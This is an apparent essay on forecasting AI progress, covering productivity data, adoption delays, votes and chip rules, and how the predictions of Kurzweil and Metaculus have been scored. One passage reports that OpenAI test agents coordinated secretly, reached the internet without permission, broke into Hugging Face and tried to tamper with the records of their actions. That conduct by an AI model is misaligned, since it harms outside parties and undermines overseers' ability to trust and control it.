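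This gap may mean that investors are spending too little because they cannot foresee the results and must bear the risk of being wrong. It may instead mean that they doubt the link between compute and automation, on which the rest of the model depends. GATE treats all tasks alike, so enough computing automates plumbing as well as bookkeeping, and it leaves out regulation. Its outputs are better evidence of how rapid automation would affect growth than of when it will happen.

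### Productivity and GDP in late 2026

None of this acceleration appears in the national statistics so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That is about the average since 1947, and at this rate output per hour doubles every 33 years.

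AI's clearest effect on output comes from building data centres, which the economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money pays for imports. If an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so GDP does not change. Including the effect of rising share prices on spending, Furman puts the gain at about 0.6%. He describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

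Both of Furman's figures measure demand. Builders and shareholders spend more whether or not the data centres produce anything valuable, so the figures would be much the same in either of Quiggin's scenarios. Output per hour is the better test, though it can lag. Computers had been spreading through American offices for two decades before productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% between 1995 and 2004, and organisations may again be slow to change how they work. Even that surge, the largest that computing has produced, was far below 20%.

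The 2.1% productivity figure sets a rough upper limit on AI's effect so far. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If AI caused all of the difference between the two rates, it saved about 0.6% of the country's working time in a year. That rules out rapid automation of the whole economy, but a single occupation could still have changed drastically. Software developers make up about 1% of American workers, so halving the time their work takes would save only 0.5%. The forecasts for 2027 depend on a few thousand researchers, whose output could rise tenfold without visibly changing the national figure.

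## The human, social and institutional factors that forecasts leave out

Bottlenecks and weak demand can slow AI down even if everyone wants it to spread as fast as possible. People can also decide to slow it down or speed it up, but most forecasts have no input for such decisions. The critique is that a trend line treats the choices of people, firms and governments as fixed.

Trend lines reflect past choices. Training compute grew as fast as it did because companies chose to keep raising their spending, and investors, electricity suppliers and governments went along. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that these choices will keep having the same combined effect until the trend reaches the threshold. The 1960 population forecast failed because it made the same kind of assumption, with no term for couples deciding to have fewer children.

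### Forecasts that make AI look inevitable

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini sort writers by how they treat this assumption. Strong "transformationalists", such as Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the transformation as certain. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also fit curves to long stretches of history, but they choose a different curve. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over long periods. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

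Fisher and Severini most strongly criticize writers who treat technology as a force with its own direction. Vinge wrote in 1983 that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the process that would cause it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, sometimes attributes rapid growth to demand, costs and incentives, and elsewhere treats it as a built-in property of technology. If growth is built in, nobody's decisions can change the date of the singularity. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticize books on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They write that these books describe a solvent that dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress behind.

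This criticism applies more strongly to Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 than to forecasts of 2027. Fisher and Severini write that anyone who expects AGI soon must believe that the course of history stays much the same over the long term and that technology keeps growing exponentially. But a forecast based on time horizons needs its trend to last for only about nine doublings, or three years at the recent pace. Such a forecast can still fail, but it depends on far less staying the same.

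By 1998, some of Vinge's first readers had argued that a superintelligence could change the physical world only with money, materials and the cooperation of companies and people, so it would have to work largely at their pace. They expected change to speed up a great deal, but not so much that its curve would come close to vertical. One of them also noticed that observers tend to plot whatever is growing fastest at the time, which was first population, then energy use, then space travel, then computing.

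### How quickly people and firms adopt a technology

People make many decisions between the time an AI can first do a task and the time the economy changes. In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. An AI first gains an ability, usually inside the company that developed it. Products and workplaces then use that ability, and later it affects productivity, jobs or relations between states. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

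In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap reflects the time employers would need to put the machines to work. Some of it probably also reflects the wording of the questions, since small changes in phrasing can move the answers about the same event by ten to fifteen years.

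The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people will adopt AI slowly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's slides on the paper divide this process into stages. The first is an invention, such as a language model, and the second is a product, such as an AI code editor. People then start to use the product, and finally they adapt their habits and organisations to it. Each stage has its own speed, and testing the model reveals little about whether the product is useful.

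Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it on real patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help to doctors who had not yet noticed the illness. Hospitals with such an experience will test the next tool slowly, even if it scores well.

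A historical example is the electrification of factories, which David (1990) studied to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Thomas Edison patented the light bulb in 1880. Twenty years later, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of US homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. A typical factory had one steam engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners who bought a large electric motor put it in the engine's place and kept the belts, which saved little.

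The large gains from electricity came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. Productivity grew quickly only in the 1920s, when motors drove a little over half of factory machinery. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the result as a new kind of factory that needed less capital and less labour for the same output. War and new laws also helped by ending mass immigration from Europe. Wages rose, and owners had more reason to save labour.

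In an economic forecast, the speed of adoption determines how long a gain takes to arrive. If AI raises output per hour by 50% in any firm that reorganises its work around it, output per hour across the economy will be 25% higher once firms that produce half of all output have reorganised. If that takes twenty years, as it did with motors, the gain adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth. If it takes two years, the gain adds about 12.

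People have taken up AI far faster than they took up electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, because users needed only a web browser. But user counts show only how many people have tried a product, and firms take longer to reorganise around it. Users can also misjudge what they gain. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Later tools did better, so the result is stronger evidence of how badly people can misjudge their own speed than of what AI can do now.

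Forecasts of adoption can also be too low. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. The share in the United States is now about 92%.

The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects does not cover superintelligent AI, which is the kind Good and Vinge forecast. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of how people and AI will share work to superintelligent AI, which they find incoherent as usually conceived. If such AI is possible, it might help firms reorganise and so shorten the delay. The history of electric motors is good evidence about how present AI products will spread, but it cannot show how long adoption would take if a machine planned its own introduction.

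### Votes, chip rules and calls to pause

On 3 November 2026 US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

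These votes matter to forecasts of computing power. A town that refuses a building cannot stop the company from buying chips and looking for another site. One refusal therefore delays the company by a few months, but refusals in most of the places with enough electricity would slow the whole trend. Forty local votes do not show which of these will happen.

The votes show that concerns about bills and water can set off a political reaction. Sarma and colleagues observe that governments did not change policy dramatically when AI passed professional exams or mastered tests that were supposed to last for years. A forecaster who expects politicians to step in once AI reaches a certain level of ability may therefore be watching the wrong measure.

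Chip rules affect the same input, but mainly for companies that trail the leaders. Since 19 November 2026 the US government has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used such centres abroad to run chips they could not import. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. A forecast of when the first company will build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) hardly changes, since the leading companies are American. The rule may still affect that forecast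 indirectly, because a company with a longer lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

Calls to slow or stop AI development have so far produced declarations. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, but the United States and China did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. These efforts do not lengthen doubling times today, but they are relevant to the chance that governments will act later.

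Chan and colleagues write that governments could limit how much AI abilities may rise in a given period, develop ways to check that other countries keep to an agreement, and prepare to pause particular research programs in data centres. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one, which would affect which company arrives first more than when it arrives.

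### Decisions inside AI companies

Companies can also decide to hold a model back. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

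If a company withholds a model from the public, forecasts of economic growth or medical progress should shift later. The company's own researchers can still use the model to develop better AI, so that feedback slows only if the company stops training or stops letting the model do research.

Withheld models also distort the data, because forecasters outside the companies mostly measure models that the public can use. If a trend doubles every four months and a company starts holding its models back for eight months, the public frontier falls two doublings, or a factor of four, behind the real one. The trend would seem to flatten even though research continued as before. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

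An accident could stop AI development rather than just delay it. In 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its AI agents a set of hacking tests, with each agent isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI kept developing AI afterwards, but a worse incident might stop a company.

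Companies that want to slow AI development together face a legal obstacle. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Each company can still slow down alone, but it risks losing its lead.

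### Trials, consent and trust in medical enhancement

Unlike a forecast of machine intelligence alone, Kurzweil's merger of people and machines depends on millions of healthy people agreeing to have devices put into their bodies. A paralysed person may accept brain surgery for the chance to control a computer, but a healthy person has much more to lose and less to gain, so regulators have to ask for stronger evidence of safety.

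Ruling out rare harms takes large trials. If n people receive a device and none of them suffers a certain harm, the true risk of that harm is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. To show that a serious harm affects fewer than one person in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people without a single case, and for one in 100,000 they need 300,000. Even if none of Neuralink's 21 trial participants had suffered a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as 13%. AI can help to design a better implant, but people still have to live with it for years before anyone knows its long-term effects.

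Loss of trust can also delay a technology. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators found that the consent form had not mentioned that monkeys died after receiving a similar treatment, and suspended the university's gene therapy trials. Many companies and investors left the field. The United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. The price of reading DNA kept falling quickly through those years, so a forecast based only on that price would have missed the delay.

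Most US adults also say they do not want a brain chip. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, only about one in five wanted a chip that would let them process information faster. 56% said widespread use of such chips would be bad for society, and 13% said it would be good. Such opinions can change quickly once a product works and people's friends have it, and a survey about an imaginary device is weak evidence of how people would respond to a real one. But even ten years of reluctance would delay the merger past the date Kurzweil predicts.

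### What pushes the other way

Human choices can also bring a date forward. Fisher and Severini extend Vinge's argument from competition, writing that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Sarma and colleagues argue that competition affects AI investment too. A company may spend heavily without being convinced that AGI is near, because falling behind a rival that reached it would be catastrophic.

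Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are already spending a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Governments could add to this spending, and they have sped up technology before. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived quickly partly because the US government paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The usual pace of medical testing therefore depends on biology and on what society is willing to pay and risk.

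Competition between states can also halt progress. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that fears a rival's intelligence explosion might take or threaten pre-emptive action. An attack on data centres or chip factories would delay every predicted advance that depends on them.

The most important reply to the argument from slow adoption is that AI research takes place inside a few companies, which do not have to wait for anyone else. Anthropic reported that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If the starting share was 3%, and both changes followed S-curves, this change was about 25 times as fast as the switch to electric motors between 1900 and 1920. Anthropic needed no new buildings, its staff understood the tool because they had made it, and programmers can test code at once. The share of code written by AI is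 a poor measure of how much research has sped up, but its rise shows that organisational habits need not hold such a company back for decades.

AI companies depend on customers and investors for money. If firms adopt AI slowly, revenue will disappoint, investors will become cautious and training compute will grow more slowly. Because this takes time, slow adoption matters little to a forecast for next year but a good deal to one for 2035.

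### Why many forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027, Forethought's estimates and Epoch AI's economic model all leave out regulation. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement continue. They say a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or government intervention could break this assumption, but they do not work out what would follow.

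Forecasters have reasonable grounds for this condition. They know more about computers than about politics, and if a forecast that combined the two failed, it would be hard to tell which part was wrong. To decide whether to act, a government also needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. And a forecast that included people's reaction to it would be circular, because an alarming date might cause a slowdown that makes the date wrong.

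The condition tends to get lost when people quote the date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a SAR before 2028 without a slowdown, and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 20%, the overall chance is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If the chance of a slowdown is 60%, the overall chance is 26%. Two people can therefore agree on every technical question and still give very different dates, and someone who hears only the dates cannot tell that they disagree about politics.

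### Putting choices into the calculation

A forecaster can include human choices in at least three ways, each changing a different part of the calculation. As an invented example, suppose that in January 2027 AI needs nine more doublings of its time horizon to reach some threshold, and that each doubling takes four months. If nothing slows progress, AI reaches the threshold after 36 months, in January 2030. Suppose also that half of the progress comes from growth in computing power and half from better methods.

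The simplest way to include social and political factors in a forecast is to write down several futures and give each a probability. Suppose growth in computing power accounts for half of progress, and the wait at the current pace is 36 months. In one future, governments fund a race and computing power doubles twice as often as now, so total progress runs 1.5 times as fast and the wait falls to 24 months. In another, votes and chip rules make computing power double half as often, so total progress falls to 75% of its current speed and the wait grows to 48 months. In a third, governments stop all development for four years.

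| Future | Probability | Wait | AI reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-funded race | 15% | 24 months | January 2029 |
| No change | 45% | 36 months | January 2030 |
| Slower growth in computing | 25% | 48 months | January 2031 |
| Four-year halt | 15% | 84 months | January 2034 |

The median is still January 2030, the same as if nobody had made any choices, but the average wait is eight months longer, at 44 months. Almost all of the change is in the late dates, so a forecaster who publishes only a median can leave out politics without anyone noticing. If the four futures instead had probabilities of 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, the median would be January 2031 and the average September 2031.

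Another way is to give a halt a certain chance in each year. If the yearly chance is h, the chance of getting through n years without a halt is (1 − h)^n:

| Yearly chance of a halt | No halt in 3 years | No halt in 10 years | No halt in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 1% |

A halt within three years is more likely than not only if its yearly chance is above 21%. Over twenty years the threshold falls to 3.4%, and over the forty years between Kurzweil's 2005 book and his date of 2045, it falls to 1.7%. Human choices are therefore a serious objection to long forecasts even if a halt is unlikely in any one year, but to a forecast for 2027 or 2028 only if the yearly chance is quite high. The calculation assumes a constant chance, which is probably wrong, because the chance should rise as AI becomes more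 frightening and may fall if rival states are racing.

Delays and resistance can also enter the growth equation itself. A law that required three months of outside testing before a company could use a new model in its own research would set a minimum generation time, and a fixed delay of that kind rules out infinite growth on any date. Resistance that grows with the technology needs a second term:

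dA/dt = kA^p − cA^q.

The first term is the feedback that drives growth, and the second represents everything that resists it, from lawsuits to failed trials. If q is larger than p, resistance eventually equals the feedback, and growth stops when A reaches (k/c)^(1/(q−p)). If q is smaller than p, resistance may hold growth back at the start, but once the feedback exceeds it, A still goes to infinity on a definite date. For example, suppose p = 2, q = 3, the ceiling is 2,000, and A starts at 100, growing about 2% a year. Growth then rises to a peak of 10% a year when A reaches 1,000 and falls to zero as A approaches 2,000. One of Vinge's critics wrote in 1998 that a simple resistance term can remove any singularity, but that is true only if the resistance grows faster than the feedback, and nobody has measured q.

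The numbers in these examples are invented because almost no real ones exist. Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has a validated model for predicting how society will change from what AI can do, and they rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least reliable signals. They want economists, historians and organisational researchers to join a field dominated by computer scientists. They also want data on how many firms use AI, how often and for which tasks, and a separate model of the obstacles in each industry.

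The review also recommends changing the questions that forecasters answer. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance, so the review calls for forecasts of how the dates would shift under different investment, strategic and diplomatic choices. Nobody can yet score forecasters on AGI, so it recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The same method would work for human choices. Forecasters could estimate how many of the data centres that voters rejected in November 2026 will find another site within a year, or how long the leading companies will wait before releasing their next models, and everyone could check the answers by the end of 2027.

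## How past forecasts have turned out

Von Foerster's date for infinite population passed in November 2026, and Vinge's range of dates for superhuman intelligence ends in 2030. A single date is weak evidence of how well a forecaster's method works, so several people have scored large sets of smaller predictions. Kurzweil's are the most useful for this because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* makes hundreds of separate predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

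### Kurzweil's own score and the volunteers' scores

In January 2010 Kurzweil wrote that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 had come true or would do so within a few years, according to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critique by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant a few years late, which he thought fair because his book gave dates by decade. The first two groups make up 86% of the predictions, a figure his business partner Peter Diamandis still put in the title of a 2026 article, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*.

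Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an outside check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and reported it in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, and together they made 531 judgements. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, made 204 more.

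Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 people made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results, which are in the last row here:

| Judge | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
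| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's 9 volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The 34 volunteers agreed moderately well. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.97 per statement. It would have been 1.4 if they had spread their answers evenly over the scale, and 2 if half had chosen the lowest rating and half the highest. They were unanimous on five statements, all of which they rated false.

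### Why the scores differ so much

Undecided cases explain little of the gap, because Armstrong's first group would still give Kurzweil only 54% if every "cannot decide" counted as true. Strict dating also explains little of it, because Armstrong let his volunteers count anything that had come true by 2011.

Most of the gap comes from different readings of ordinary words. Kurzweil predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and he counted this as correct because people pinned iPods to their blouses. He also predicted that some displays would project images directly onto the eye, and he pointed out that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but a reader in 1999 would probably have expected to see people wearing such displays. He cited image sensors with stacked circuits to defend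 his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. Rennie answered with a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would reach only about 6% of the non-memory market by 2015.

Armstrong's rules, in his companion post *Assessing Kurzweil*, were stricter than the ones Kurzweil used to grade himself. Volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood a prediction to mean, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They could not give ambiguous sentences the benefit of the doubt. Both methods are biased, because Kurzweil had a reputation to protect and the volunteers may not have known about products that only the US Army or Japanese factories used.

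A forecast's score also depends on how the judge divides it into statements. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel but said local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, though the second was an easy prediction. Splitting can lower a score too, since one wrong idea about virtual reality produced several false statements about 2019.

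The percentage of a forecaster's predictions that come true also means little without a measure of how difficult they were. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7% correct. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the software engineer Steve Yegge 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, so his comparison is not a fair sample, but Caplan's score shows how much caution can raise a percentage.

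The investor Nathan Benaich publishes about ten predictions a year in his State of AI Report and scores them himself, counting one as a hit only if all its conditions hold. For the past year he recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

### Which kinds of prediction failed

Kurzweil expected a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 to do 2 × 10^16 operations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an Apple desktop computer and finds the Apple about a thousand times too slow. Graphics cards are a fairer comparison. Five of the fastest consumer cards of the time together cost about $6,000 and did roughly 7 × 10^13 operations per second, which is about 300 times too slow. At one doubling every 16 months, closing that gap would take about 11 years. Kurzweil also wrongly predicted that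 carbon nanotube circuits would be widespread by 2019.

Kurzweil did better on AI ability. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, but the first smartphone translation apps only appeared that year, and good ones took most of another decade. One reader of Armstrong's results, looking back in 2020, thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but was generally much better on software. This is surprising because he is known for his hardware charts, but a small error in a growth rate compounds over twenty years, and he mostly predicted software abilities without giving a speed or a price.

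**Medicine and nanotechnology.** In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu traces part of the error to Kurzweil's starting figure of almost half a year gained per year, when the actual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, and by 2024 to the early 2030s. On cancer, Rennie found a passage in the 1999 book that could count as right whether or not treatment improved. A fictional interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have ended most cancers as major killers, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict it. Kurzweil was more cautious about nanotechnology in the short term, correctly predicting that engineers would not yet consider it practical in 2009.

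By 2009, most people were supposed to write by dictating and make routine purchases by talking to an animated virtual salesperson. Software would teach schoolchildren while teachers looked after their motivation. Every volunteer rated five statements about 2019 false, all of them about virtual reality in daily life, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

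Some of these misses depended on what people and institutions chose to do. Dictation software worked for years while most people went on typing. Kurzweil also predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. This was false in 2019 but became true in many countries a few months later, when governments closed schools and offices during the pandemic, though the technology had hardly changed. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* counted these predictions as misses because Armstrong had told the volunteers to ignore the pandemic.

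Human choices do not explain every failed forecast. In 2019 nobody could buy a fully convincing virtual sense of touch at any price, and institutional resistance was not the reason there was no $6,000 computer with the power of a brain. One of Armstrong's readers searched the 2019 ratings for groups of predictions that succeeded or failed together, and the strongest pattern accounted for only 14% of the variation. Some of Kurzweil's best predictions were also about society, such as that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the critics' argument. Human choices delayed the everyday use of technologies that already worked, but the misses in hardware and medicine came mainly from wrong growth rates and missing knowledge.

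Recent predictions give a little more support, though five cases are too few to prove anything. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker from AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent forecasts by September. The only one that came true was about a test of ability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Three of the four that failed were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

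### Whether forecasters predict their own rescue

Someone who expects the singularity to bring immortality has a motive to date it before their own death. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, proposed a law based on this suspicion in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and reported in a 1993 talk that the dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. She did not keep the data. Kelly then gathered predictions of the singularity and found that half of them fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. This result is much weaker than Maes's, because a lifespan of 100 allows a wide range of dates.

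Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test whether people predict that it will arrive just in time for themselves. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in 12 of these (22%) the predicted date fell within five years of the expected death. That is about three more than if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, which would have given about 17%. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and the number of years until their predicted dates, whereas older forecasters would give nearer dates if people predicted AI just in time for themselves.

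Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts notes that the law could still hold for mind copying and the singularity, the subjects of Maes's talk. Kurzweil's forecast fits the law, since he was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045 and has said he intends to live to see it. Von Foerster's does not, because he would have been 115 on the date he predicted.

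Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Their conclusion that experts did no better than amateurs was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column about how people had argued as one about who those people were. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by researchers working on general AI lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The groups' predictions therefore differ, but the data are sparse and cannot show which group is right.

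### How the dates on Metaculus have moved

The predicted dates for general AI on Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one, have moved much closer to the present. A date that always stayed twenty years ahead would give no information. Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. It requires a single system that can, among other things, solve the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, in which judges can send text, images and audio. It also requires robotic skill, such as assembling a complicated model car from its instructions.

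| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | 2062 |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – |
| April 2026 | – | 2032 |
| November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The figures in the first three rows for the easier question come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 2020 and April 2026 figures for the harder question.

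The harder question's median has moved 32 years earlier in less than seven years. Good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so a shift of this size suggests that the 2020 forecasters gave far too little weight to fast progress. The crowd can also overreact. The easier question's median jumped almost 17 years earlier around the release of ChatGPT, then slipped back by 21 months over the next two years or so. Part of the slip comes from the question's odd list of requirements. By October 2025 AI had already won that gold medal in mathematics, but nobody had much reason to build one system that met the whole list.

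Individual forecasts also vary widely around the median. In an earlier snapshot of Metaculus's harder question, the median was November 2031, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from June 2027 to April 2042.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate, and most of their recent errors came from expecting progress to be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI researchers came closer but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies expected progress to be a little too fast. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast from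 a group of mostly junior AI professionals was mostly right on five tests related to AI research. A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers also held up well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that only one milestone fell outside the range the researchers had been 90% sure of, though its assessment of a later survey was much less favorable.

### Kurzweil's 2029 date in December 2026

The weaker form of Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, and he has bet the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on it. Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as human as two or more of the people.

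AI has already passed a shorter version of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. GPT-4.5, told to play a character, passed as the human 73% of the time. A two-hour test with a determined judge is much harder, because the program has to keep its story consistent and hide how much it knows. But general ability is no longer the main obstacle, and developers have three years left. Kurzweil will probably win if someone runs the test properly. He would then be right about the date, but his reasoning would be partly wrong, because he expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain.

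The harder Metaculus question also requires robotic skill and a single system that can do everything. Its median forecast is April 2030, which implies slightly less than an even chance of general AI by the end of 2029, Kurzweil's date. In 2020 the Metaculus median was more than thirty years later than his date, and now it is four months later. That narrowing is the best thing in his record. It also counts against a proposal by some readers of Armstrong's scores to add ten years to Kurzweil's dates or double their distance from 1999, which would move 2029 to 2039 or 2059.

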